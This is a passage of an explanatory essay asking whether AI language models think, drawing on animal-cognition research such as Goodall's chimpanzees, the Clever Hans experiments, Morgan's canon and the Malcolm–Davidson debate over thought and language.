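# Can AI Systems Be Said to Think? Evidence from Animal Research and the Role of Definitions

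## What kind of question "does it think?" is

People have long asked whether animals can think, and more recently whether machines can. The spread of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has turned the question into a practical dispute. These systems hold conversations, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and researchers disagree about whether any of that amounts to thinking. They disagree partly about the evidence, meaning what the systems can do and how they do it, and partly about what the word "think" means. A person who applies the word only to humans, or only to living things, will not change position because a machine passes another test. Scientists who study animals met the same mixture of fact and definition long ago. Tool-making in chimpanzees is a good example because the facts are fairly simple.

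In the autumn of 1960, a few months into a field study at the Gombe Stream reserve in what is now Tanzania, Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees fishing for termites. *Jane Goodall's original tale of chimpanzees still astonishes today* (Goodall, 1963) describes how a chimpanzee scrapes the soil off a sealed passage in the termite mound, pokes a stem of grass down the hole, waits while the termites bite it, then draws the stem out and eats them. When the end of the stem bends, the chimpanzee breaks it off. If it has picked a leafy twig, it strips off the leaves before using it. Goodall counted this stripping as the crude beginnings of tool-making, because the chimpanzee was "modifying a natural object to make it suitable for a specific purpose".

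That mattered because of how people defined humans. Goodall recalled hearing from her schooldays onwards that the best definition of a human being was "man the tool-maker", in a passage reprinted in the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a woman changed the definition of man and defined what is human* (2016). Washington State University's *Meeting the Chimps* gives the reply of Louis Leakey, the Kenyan-British anthropologist who had sent Goodall to Gombe, as "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans." An essay in the magazine Asterisk comparing research on animal minds with research on language models quotes a drier version, in which Leakey told Goodall that if the finding held, "we should by definition have to accept the chimpanzee as Man".

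Leakey's options come from four statements that cannot all be true: humans are by definition the animals that make tools, a stripped twig is a tool, chimpanzees are not human, and chimpanzees strip twigs. Goodall's observation established only the last, and Leakey proposed revising one of the other three. People gave up the definition of humans. Biologists did not reclassify chimpanzees, presumably because they had other ways of telling the two species apart, such as anatomy and descent, and trusted those more.

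This suggests that "man the tool-maker" had never really worked as a definition. It was a false generalisation about creatures that everyone already knew how to identify. There were signs of this before 1960. The Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever* quotes an 1875 speech in which Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of Britain's Anthropological Institute, called the idea of man as a tool-making animal "clear, defined, and unassailable". Lane Fox then defended it with evidence that although apes throw sticks and crack nuts with stones, nobody had seen one choose special forms for special uses. A true definition would not need such evidence. Goodall likewise reported a long and heated discussion among scientists over whether any wild primate modifies objects to make tools. It would have been strange to discuss this if making tools were simply part of what "human" meant.

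Even a definition people only half believe can affect how they interpret evidence, as it did in Louis Leakey's own work. In 1959 Mary Leakey dug up a skull among many stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Louis named the creature *Zinjanthropus* and thought it had made the tools. A few years later the team had remains of a larger-brained species, which Louis and two colleagues placed in our genus as *Homo habilis*. They now thought *Homo habilis* was the more advanced toolmaker and *Zinjanthropus* was probably an intruder at the site or a victim. Hawks writes in *All the hominins made tools* that many scientists took this reversal as proof that only *Homo* made stone tools. They took about two decades to reconsider, although the group that includes *Zinjanthropus* is found with stone and bone tools from the whole period it lived alongside *Homo*.

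### Three questions and three kinds of definition

When the term is "think" rather than "make tools", it helps to separate three questions: what the word means in ordinary use, what it should mean for a particular purpose, and whether a given system does what the word describes.

People who study language can answer the question of how people ordinarily use the word "think". English speakers say that a slow computer "is thinking", which shows how they use the word but not whether the computer thinks. People can choose what the word should mean for a particular purpose, and some choices are better than others. A psychologist who wants to compare crows with children, for example, needs a meaning that applies to subjects that cannot talk. Researchers must settle on a meaning before they can use observation and experiment to investigate whether a given system thinks. Alan Turing, the mathematician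 and pioneer of computing, found the ordinary meaning such a poor guide that in 1950 he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test.

Many arguments about AI mix up these questions. One person says that a chatbot cannot think because thinking is something living things do, another replies that the chatbot has just solved a hard problem, and neither has contradicted the other. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that authors in different disciplines use words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" differently, and risk talking past one another unless they make clear what they mean.

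Definitions likewise differ in purpose. A reported definition describes how people use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes one from the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who defines anthropomorphism as attributing human qualities to other animals, "usually with the implication it is done without sound justification". The word "usually" shows that she is describing how people use the term, and a survey of speakers could prove her wrong.

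A stipulated definition is a meaning that somebody assigns to a word for a purpose. The same encyclopedia entry grants that scholars disagree about how to define cognition, and then adopts "for our purposes" another formula of Shettleworth's: cognition is the set of mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information from their surroundings. Nobody can refute this, though one may find it unhelpful. It also shows how a stipulation can go astray outside the job it was made for. Read to the letter, it excludes every computer, since it mentions only animals. Yet the entry goes on to discuss AI at some length, including a 2022 experiment that set the same tasks to artificial agents and to children aged six to ten. The word "animals" marks out what the field studies, and a critic who quoted the formula to prove that machines have no cognition would be getting a verdict out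 of an accident of wording. (A bespoke definition, which somebody writes for one kind of system so that it is sure to pass or sure to fail, produces such verdicts by design.)

A theoretical definition states what a thing is according to the best available explanation of it. Chemists once recognised acids largely by their sour taste and their effect on dyes. They later defined an acid as a substance that gives up protons, because this explained the taste, the dyes and much else. Evidence can count for or against such a definition because the definition depends on the theory behind it. No theoretical definition of thinking has been accepted in this way, which is one reason why people rely so heavily on the other two kinds of definition.

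### Could not, or does not

The philosopher Brian Keeley drew a closely matching distinction in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, categorical anthropomorphism is the mistake of crediting something with a quality it could not possibly have. If only humans can have souls, then saying that a dog has one is a category mistake, and it is false whatever the dog is like. Situational anthropomorphism is the mistake of crediting something with a quality it could have but does not. An example from Rosenqvist's introductory essay *Animal Minds* fits this second kind. Cats probably do not plot revenge, though their owners may think they do. Because the concept of a cat does not rule out plotting, one has to study cats to find out whether they do it.

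A charge of categorical anthropomorphism treats "does it think?" as a question about definitions, while a charge of situational anthropomorphism treats it as a question about facts. Critics often don't say which charge they mean. Karlsson (2012), in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, notes that academics still use the charge to silence people who write about the emotional lives of animals, and that they have treated projecting human properties onto animals as a category error. If anthropomorphism means giving animals traits that only humans have, making the charge requires knowing which traits those are. One might expect researchers to look for a trait in animals before calling it uniquely human, but the philosopher of animal minds Kristin Andrews writes in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2011) that too often they rule it out with an argument made in advance. The primatologist Frans de Waal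 coined the word "anthropodenial" for the resulting blindness to humanlike characteristics in other animals.

Keeley's distinction does not exactly match the one between definitional and empirical readings, because "could not" may rest on a theory as well as on the meaning of a word. The encyclopedia entry uses insight and episodic memory (the memory of particular past events) as examples. If these are products of evolution and individual development, there is no reason in principle why other animals should lack them, but if people acquire them through a culture that depends on language, we should not expect them in a species without language. On the second view, an animal without language "could not" have episodic memory, but evidence against the theory would also be evidence against that claim. Someone who says "could not" and cannot name any finding that would change their mind is relying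 only on the meaning of the word.

### What "think" can mean

People who agree to look at evidence may still look for different things, because the word "think" covers several activities. Rosenqvist illustrates human thinking with the example of ordering takeout, in which a person considers which restaurant to use, how much to spend and what their partner might like. Even this ordinary task can involve at least four things that people call thinking.

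- Believing that something is so, as when someone thinks that the restaurant is open. A belief in this sense can be false, and a person can hold it while attending to something else.
- Reasoning from one thought to another. The restaurant closes on Mondays, today is Monday, so it will have to be the other one.
- Considering what is absent, such as a meal that nobody has cooked yet or the tastes of a partner who is still at work.
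- Conscious reflection, in which the person is aware of turning the matter over.

Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another, as Goodall's chimpanzees show. Besides fishing at the mounds, some of them broke off a twig and carried it for as much as half a mile, from one termite hill to the next, when none of the hills was ready for feeding. It is natural to say that such an animal is thinking about termites. If that means considering something absent, the observation is some evidence for it, since the chimpanzee carried the tool before there was food to use it on. If it means reasoning, the evidence is much weaker. The chimpanzee may have worked out that it would need a twig, or it may have picked up a routine because carrying twigs had so often ended in a meal. The second explanation is associative learning, in which an animal links events, or its own actions and their results,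 through repeated pairing or reward. Goodall thought it almost certain that the apes pass the practice on by watching and imitating one another, but that would explain how a chimpanzee acquires the habit, not what goes on in its mind when it carries the twig. The observation provides almost no evidence about conscious reflection.

Comparative cognition, the study of how different species learn, remember, reason and decide, constantly faces the difficulty that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Goodall could settle the argument over tool-making by watching chimpanzees strip twigs and use them. Researchers can't watch an inference, so they have to design situations in which an animal that reasons would act differently from one that has only been trained.

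### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections with adjustable weights. It learns from text rather than following rules that developers write by hand. As Millière and Buckner explain, developers break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train the network to estimate the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", for instance, it should give "be" a very high probability. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in these estimates, using a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Most current models have a design called the transformer, in which the network refines its numerical representation of each token by drawing on other tokens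 in the passage. This lets it connect a pronoun such as "it" with the noun the pronoun stands for. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A network with only this training is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its own answers before they release it as a chatbot.

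None of this settles whether the model thinks. The goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. A network that learns only to predict text may, along the way, develop the ability to translate or solve mathematical problems. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a system trained to predict the next token only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. That argument also overlooks later training, which has other aims. Rejecting it does not show that language models reason. Millière and Buckner hold that evidence of reasoning has to come from studying the trained systems, both in controlled tests of behaviour and by tracing the internal processes that produce it.

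Some limits do follow from the design. Mathematicians can prove that a given kind of transformer cannot solve certain computational problems unless its makers change the architecture or the way it produces answers. This impossibility does not depend on the meaning of "think". It would count against thinking only if thinking required solving those problems, and that would need a separate argument.

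### Thinking and consciousness

Many people who deny that machines think do so because they feel that a chatbot has no conscious experience. Research on animals gives a reason to keep consciousness and thinking apart. Rosenqvist treats them as different things that researchers may attribute to an animal when interpreting its behaviour, separately or together, and the evidence for each looks different. When experimenters gave hermit crabs small electric shocks, the crabs generally left their shells, but they often put up with the shocks if they could smell a predator. Researchers cite this as evidence that crabs feel pain, since a mere reflex would not involve weighing one danger against another. Rats searching for food seem to balance trying new places against returning to familiar ones in a strategic way, which Rosenqvist offers as evidence of complex thinking. Someone could accept that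 the rats are thinking and still have no view about what, if anything, they feel.

Consciousness is part of the meaning of conscious reflection, but not of believing, reasoning or considering what is absent. Anyone who argues that a system does not reason because it is not conscious has to show why reasoning needs consciousness, as some philosophers have tried to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution in applying rich psychological terms to AI, partly because some of them suggest that the system can do wrong or be wronged. That is a sensible consideration when choosing what a word should mean for a given purpose, but it does not affect what the system does.

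## Clever Hans: a claim of animal thought that a test refuted

In the autumn of 1904, a small group of researchers in Berlin designed a test to find out whether a horse called Hans was reasoning or responding to training. Pfungst ran most of the experiments himself and describes them in full in *Clever Hans* (1911).

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years teaching him in a courtyard with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Von Osten rewarded right answers with bread or carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot, or by nodding or shaking his head. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine, then ten, for 9/10. For the factors of 28 he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He spelled words by tapping the row and column of each letter on the chart, and he could indicate which note to remove from a dissonant chord.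 Experienced teachers judged him to be at about the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen.

Most critics suspected a trick, but it was hard to see how one could work. Von Osten charged nothing for his daily demonstrations. Hans answered other people when von Osten was away, and professionals who knew the usual ways of signalling to a performing animal watched closely and found no signal.

In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, who headed the university's Psychological Institute, met to investigate. They asked only whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands while he questioned Hans, and none saw a sign. They reported unanimously that there was no trickery. They also thought unintentional signs of any familiar kind were out of the question, and they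 recommended a serious investigation. Many people took this to mean that experts had certified that Hans could think, though the commission had not said so.

The commission's own records contain a hint that Hans couldn't calculate. On the second day the zoologist Schillings, who often worked with Hans, told him a number and left. Von Osten, who had not heard the number, then asked Hans to do a calculation with it. In five such trials Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. Pfungst later suggested that some onlookers still had that number in mind and that Hans was responding to one of them.

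### With and without the answer

Pfungst began the main experiments in October, with Stumpf supervising. He reasoned that if Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer, von Osten would be right and the inquiry could stop. If Hans could answer only when somebody knew, he must be getting help from people.

Pfungst held up number cards that only Hans could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with trials in which the questioner knew the answer, so tiredness or a bad day could not explain Hans's failures when nobody else knew it.

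| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a given word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In one run, von Osten himself asked the questions. Hans tapped 14 for a card showing an 8 when von Osten had not seen it, then 8 when he had. The few successes in the right-hand column are about what one would expect from luck. Hans did a little better on a calendar test, with 4 right out of 14, but his caretaker was standing by and knew those four answers.

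Pfungst next wanted to know which sense Hans relied on for help. He fitted Hans with large blinders and stood to one side. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right (6%) when he could not see the questioner. With the blinders still on, he got 89% of 56 answers right when the questioner stepped forward into view, so the blinders themselves had not caused his errors. (In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeked.) These figures compare trials in which Hans could and could not see the questioner, though popular retellings often give them as the rates for questioners who did and did not know the answer.

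In an earlier attempt at the experiment, the blinders were too small, and Hans strained so hard to see around them that in 39 of 108 trials it was unclear whether he could see the questioner. He answered correctly in 72% of those trials. It would have been easy to count them as trials in which he could not see, and to conclude wrongly that he did not need to see the questioner to answer correctly.

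### The cue

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Von Osten was almost certainly unaware of these movements. Pfungst made them too, and had been getting correct answers from Hans before he noticed that he was doing so.

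Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result. If Pfungst stooped without asking anything, Hans started tapping.

The cue also accounted for things that admirers had taken as signs of intelligence. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as though he knew how far he had to go. In fact von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers, and the further a questioner leaned, the faster Hans tapped. When Hans was wrong he was often wrong by one, which looks like a slip in counting but also fits a head movement that came a moment too early or too late. (Psychologists now use the term signature testing for identifying a mental process partly by its characteristic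 errors.)

### What the claim ruled out

The claim that Hans could calculate was empirical. If it was true, he should have done equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer, but his success depended almost entirely on the questioner knowing it. Pfungst had also said beforehand what result would have proved von Osten right.

Von Osten's supporters replied that Hans could tell when a questioner was ignorant, lost respect for such a person and gave silly answers for fun. If they could explain away every failure like this, no observation would count against their claim. But the reply does not explain the trials with deliberate movements, in which the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view. Hans still tapped 20 when the answer was 13.

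Someone who believed that only humans can calculate, by definition, would have been right about Hans without testing him, but would not have learned that a horse can respond to a head movement too slight for a circus manager to notice.

Stumpf argued that the failure of four years of patient teaching to produce a trace of conceptual thought supported the old philosophical view that animals, at least up to the level of hoofed mammals, are incapable of it. Pfungst was more careful. He pointed out that domestication and life in a stall might have dulled the horse's mind, and that nobody had yet suggested a suitable way to detect conceptual thought in animals. Von Osten's lessons also gave Hans little reason to learn arithmetic, since he could get just as many carrots by watching his teacher. The tests didn't cover every sense of "think", and Hans may well have believed that a carrot was coming.

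### Morgan's canon

Passing the test would not have settled whether Hans could calculate. Two authors had already published the theory that he relied on an enormous memory. A horse that had memorised seven taps as the response to "three and four" would get the sum right whoever asked, without calculating. Pfungst's experiments also ruled out this theory, because a horse with a good memory for numerals would not have needed help with number cards. But two explanations often fit everything that researchers have observed, and the researchers then need some way to proceed.

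In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon. Researchers should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if they can explain it by one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds*, Morgan was worried about the stories of clever animals that George Romanes, a protégé of Darwin, had collected. They filled hundreds of pages, and the witnesses often mixed what they saw with what they inferred. In one story, an orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was otherwise too short to reach a key. The witness reported that the animal recognised what stood in the way of its desires, which was an inference from seeing the knots come undone.

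Morgan's remedy was to find out how a behaviour had developed. Another chapter of *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* describes Tony, a fox terrier who let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of the gate with his head and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had followed the habit from the beginning and concluded that Tony had learned it by trial and error, though a passer-by might suppose that he understood latches.

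Morgan based the canon on evolution and rejected the common reading of it as a preference for simple explanations. A sudden crack in the earth is a simpler explanation for the Grand Canyon than a river wearing it away over ages, but it is false. It may likewise be simpler to say that a dog reasoned than to trace a long history of lucky accidents. Morgan argued that higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so a species may have the lower without the higher, and researchers should not assume the higher until they have good reason to. The 1903 edition includes the qualification that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher capacity.

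Morgan's work helped inspire Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a string or working a catch. The cats found the solution by accident and then repeated it more and more quickly, and Thorndike saw no sign that they understood it. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich quote Morgan's complaint that such a box was "more likely to make a cat swear" than to make it act rationally, particularly because parts of the mechanism were out of sight. If reasoning would not have helped the cats escape, the experiment is poor evidence that they lacked it.

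The behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for much of the twentieth century, went further and used the canon to justify leaving minds out of their explanations altogether. They instead described how behaviour varied with stimuli and rewards. Morgan had intended something very different. He thought psychologists could interpret animals only by analogy with their own minds, and wanted them to train in introspection so that they would do it well.

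Behaviourism has faded, but when a researcher reports that an animal has reasoned, critics still usually ask first whether associative learning, the explanation behaviourists favoured, could have produced the same behaviour. The question is sensible because experimenters have found associative learning in a great many species, so the one being studied is probably capable of it too. Associative learning can also produce behaviour that looks intelligent, as it did in Hans, who had learned over years of carrot rewards to stop tapping when a questioner's head went up.

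Associative explanations also have the less respectable advantage that people can nearly always devise one after seeing the results. Associative models can now reproduce some behaviour that psychologists once treated as a clear sign of reasoning, including certain results on transitive inference (working out that A outranks C from the facts that A outranks B and B outranks C). This may mean that no reasoning took place, or that association is one way of producing it. Pfungst's explanation of Hans was convincing because it fit the successes and he could also use it to make a horse tap 20 when asked for 13.

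### Is the canon a good rule?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers now reject Morgan's canon as a general rule. Elliott Sober, Simon Fitzpatrick and others object that "lower" is ambiguous. Psychologists have used it to rank sensing below conceptual thought, reflex-like responses below conscious ones, and association below everything else, and it isn't obvious that these rankings form a single scale. In Hans's case, the correct explanation was that he could not do arithmetic but noticed movements better than most people do. Stumpf admitted that he had not expected the cue to be a movement, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed. Whether this explanation is "lower" than one based on arithmetic depends on the scale used.

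A second objection is that simplicity, which some people (though not Morgan) use to defend the canon, does not always favour the lower explanation. In many experiments, chimpanzees behave as though they know what another chimpanzee can see or wants. They may have some understanding of other minds, or they may have learned a collection of rules about how others behave. Each rule is simpler than an understanding of minds, but as Michael Tomasello and Josep Call pointed out, the second account needs a new rule for each experiment. Sober thinks simplicity counts as evidence only given particular background assumptions about the case. Fitzpatrick accordingly objects to the canon as a "blanket bias" towards lower explanations.

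One problem is that the canon can be a rule about what not to conclude or a rule about what to conclude. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich find both in Morgan's book. In some passages he only declines to assume a higher faculty, and in others he holds that anyone who adopts the canon must accept the lower explanation. Declining to assume a higher faculty is ordinary caution, but accepting the lower explanation requires a reason to think it is more likely to be true, and the fact that nobody has ruled it out is not such a reason.

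Adrian Currie's version of Morgan's canon is based on how widespread a trait is likely to be. Traits that are ancient, or that evolve easily, should turn up in more species, so an explanation that relies on them is more likely to be right before anyone has studied the particular species. This is close to Morgan's own argument from evolution, and seems to be the most defensible form of the canon. But it gives only a starting estimate, which good evidence about the species can outweigh. Irina Mikhalevich also warns of circularity. If researchers choose associative learning whenever two explanations fit the evidence equally well, their records will make it look more widespread than it is, and they will then cite those records to justify the same choice in later cases. The argument also doesn't help with machines, because they aren't related to animals by descent.

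### Underrating animals

A rule that guards against overrating animals can encourage the opposite mistake of underrating them, which Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. He thought researchers could draw hypotheses about animals from human experience, as long as they then tested those hypotheses. He also thought a charge of anthropomorphism meant nothing without a specific criticism of the hypothesis. Pfungst's work on Hans was exemplary by that standard, because he took the claim seriously enough to say what would confirm it and then found out in detail why it was wrong.

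Cameron Buckner gave the name "anthropofabulation" to a subtler mistake, judging animals against an inflated picture of human thought. People may deny that an animal reasons because it relies on habits and cues it could not justify, forgetting how often humans do the same.

Pfungst also found that people can pick up associations without noticing, much as Hans and his questioners had. He asked volunteers to think of either "left" or "right" while he tried to guess which from their faces. At first one man's eyes moved left when he thought "left". Pfungst announced each guess with an arm movement, upward for "left" and downward for "right", which the man thought was irrelevant. Within about seven trials his eyes were moving up when he thought "left", and soon afterwards down when he thought "right". None of the volunteers realised that Pfungst's gestures had affected them. If unnoticed associations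 showed that a creature could not think, they would show that Pfungst's volunteers could not think either. It is fairer to put humans through the same test as the animal and see what they actually do.

### An unintended cue in an AI system

AI systems can also succeed by using cues their developers did not intend. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that sorted photographs by their content and was good at recognizing horses. They worked backwards from the program's answer to estimate how much each part of a photograph contributed to it. In some of the horse photographs, a line of text in the corner contributed most.

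The text was a tag giving the source of the photograph, and about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had one. The pictures used to test the program came from the same collection, so a good score could not show whether it was detecting horses or tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues found out much as Pfungst had, by removing the cue and then supplying it alone. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the program no longer classified it as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program classified the car as a horse.

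## Malcolm's dog: the argument that thought requires language

Hans could spell words by tapping, but only when somebody present knew the answer. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes proposed two tests for telling real people from machines built to look and behave like them. A performance like Hans's would fail both tests, and Descartes thought that animals, like machines, would fail them.

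Descartes's first test was language. He allowed that a machine might utter words, including words that suited what someone had just done to it. But in a passage that Millière and Buckner quote, he said it was inconceivable that a machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest person can. His second test was action. He called reason "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", so a creature that has it should manage when circumstances change. A machine might do some things better than we do, but he expected it to fail at others, which would show that it had only a particular arrangement of parts for each task. He thought animals showed the same pattern, because they were very skilled at only a few things.

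### Evidence of thought, or part of its definition

Descartes treated speech as evidence of thought, not as thought itself, calling it "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains how he inferred from animals' silence that they lack thought. He rejected three other explanations for the silence. A lack of speech organs could not explain it, because magpies and parrots can pronounce words, and people born deaf invent signs without using speech organs. A lack of intelligence could not explain it either, because very stupid people can speak. Nor could immaturity, because animals, unlike human infants, never grow out of their silence. The best remaining explanation was that animals have no thoughts to express.

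Descartes's view of infants confirms that this is an argument from evidence. He held that infants think although they cannot talk, which would have been a contradiction if speech had been part of what he meant by "thought".

His critics have offered rival explanations and contrary evidence. Some, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, propose that animals cannot speak because they lack recursion, the ability to build an unlimited number of expressions from a limited stock. On this view, animals may still have thoughts. Others argue that grey parrots and chimpanzees do combine signs to express thoughts. A 2001 experiment by Martin Giurfa and colleagues is relevant to the action test. They trained honeybees to choose the corridor whose colour matched the entrance room. When tested with smells instead, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. Bees trained to pick the different colour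 picked the different smell. The bees in both groups seem to have learned a general rule and applied it across senses. This falls far short of "all kinds of situations", but no human copes with every situation either, and it is unclear how much transfer Descartes should have required.

The definition of thought matters at one point in Descartes's argument. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that Descartes meant thoughts that occur to someone, the kind a person entertains or is suddenly struck by. Speech is a natural sign of such thoughts, since people can both think and say things unrelated to their surroundings or to what they are doing. Speech is a less reliable sign of thinking in other senses.

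### A dog at the wrong tree

Malcolm defended Wittgenstein's philosophy in America and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, used it to criticise Descartes's account of the mind. In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973) he told a story about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The American philosopher Donald Davidson repeats the story to dispute it in *Racionalne životinje* (a Bosnian translation of his 1982 essay "Rational Animals"). The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

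Malcolm held that people who say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak might well be right, and that they would have the right sort of evidence for saying so. The dog's mistake helps his case. The cat is in the maple, so its position cannot explain why the dog barks at the oak, and it is natural to explain the barking by saying that the dog takes the cat to be in the oak.

But Malcolm did not think that the dog *has the thought* that the cat went up the oak. As Davidson reports it, a creature thinks that something is so if it is aware that it is so (though "aware" is an awkward word when the dog is wrong), and has the thought only if it is also aware of being aware. Someone driving home may think that the bridge is open, and show it by taking that road, without the thought ever occurring to them. Malcolm held that having thoughts requires language but thinking that something is so does not.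 He called brutes thoughtless in his title because they lack thoughts in Descartes's sense, though he believed that they think.

Whether the dog really thinks this depends on what a belief is, not on how people at a window talk. Davidson had a demanding view of what counts as a belief.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson made his case in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again in "Rational Animals". His subject was what philosophers call propositional attitudes, states such as believing, hoping or intending that something is so, and he used the word "thought" for all of them. He remarked that the question of whether dogs have such states is not entirely empirical, because philosophers first have to say what evidence would be relevant. His reasoning can be set out like this:

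1. Every kind of thought depends on belief. To hope or fear that the cat went up the oak, a creature must already believe various things about cats and trees.
2. A belief has a definite content, which it owes to its place in a network of other beliefs.
3. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief. It must grasp that what it believes could be false.
4. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.
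5. Therefore a creature without language has no thoughts.

Davidson relied mainly on the claims about the concept of belief. He said the considerations about content and networks suggest only that there probably cannot be much thought without language.

The first three claims are about what it is to believe something. No experiment on dogs could refute them directly, though experiments might show whether dogs meet the conditions these claims set. The claim that only language supplies the concept of belief can be partly tested. It would be false if a creature without language could distinguish what another animal believes from what is true.

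### What the dog believes about the oak

Davidson adds that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time? In a person these would be different beliefs. Someone can believe that Lewis Carroll wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and deny that Charles Dodgson did, although they were the same man, and we can find this out by asking. Davidson saw no way to draw such distinctions for the dog, and he doubted that people are really reporting a belief if it makes no difference how they describe the tree.

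The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that when people say what a dog believes, they identify only what the belief is about, here the cat and that tree, and leave open how the dog thinks of them. Davidson answered this kind of proposal by saying that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He had no fixed list in mind, but he thought that without plenty of such beliefs there is no reason to call any belief a belief about trees.

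This is a good reason to think that the dog's conception of the oak differs from ours, but a much weaker reason to think that the dog has none, because the content of a thought can be coarse. An experienced dog may think of trees only as upright things that cats can climb and dogs cannot, even if English has no word for that concept. According to *Animal Minds*, José Luis Bermúdez and others propose that scientists study what an animal can tell apart, then define the words in their reports so that "tree" implies no more about the dog's thought than its behaviour warrants. A dog could still fail to meet such a definition, so stipulating one does not settle the question in advance.

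On that approach, a dog's behavior can help us judge which of Davidson's alternative descriptions apply to it. An experimenter could test whether a dog expects the cat to use the same tree as last time by watching what the dog does when that tree is not the nearest one. There is no reason to credit the dog with beliefs about the ages of trees unless a tree's age sometimes affects what the dog does.

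John Searle took Davidson to be arguing that if nobody can establish exactly what a creature thinks, then it does not think. He objected that a lack of proof that something exists does not prove that it doesn't. Davidson denied relying on any such principle, but without it the puzzle about descriptions is a reason to be cautious about *what* the dog believes, not to deny that it believes anything. Hans-Johann Glock, cited in Couto's *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (2022), likewise thinks that Davidson's reflections lead to an intermediate position, on which animals can have thoughts but not thoughts like those of adult humans.

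Many philosophers who credit animals with beliefs accept that language extends what a creature can think. According to the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it but not expect him to beat it tomorrow. Searle says that thoughts about money, marriages and the days of the week also require language. Bermúdez argues that a creature can think about thoughts only if it can use sentences to hold them in mind. This would rule out a good deal of reasoning in animals, but they could still think about what they can observe.

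Requiring a network of beliefs also raises problems when applied to humans. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticised the radical version of this requirement, on which no two people could have beliefs about the same thing, since no two people share all their background beliefs. Davidson can reply that he required only many beliefs, not the same ones. But then the requirement is a matter of degree, and deciding whether a dog meets it requires finding out how much the dog knows about trees.

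A more practical argument that the dog thinks is that explaining its behaviour by beliefs and desires works. Davidson accepted such explanations but did not accept that they show the dog thinks. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might do best to suppose that a missile wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that its movements will do so. That person might be justified but would still be wrong, and people who know that engineers designed the missile to destroy aeroplanes have a better explanation. Davidson conceded that dogs behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do. He therefore needed a condition for thought that dogs would fail to meet however well such explanations worked.

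### Surprise and error

Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, Davidson argued, he must not only change his belief but also be aware of the change, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. Davidson held that nobody can have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprise of this kind.

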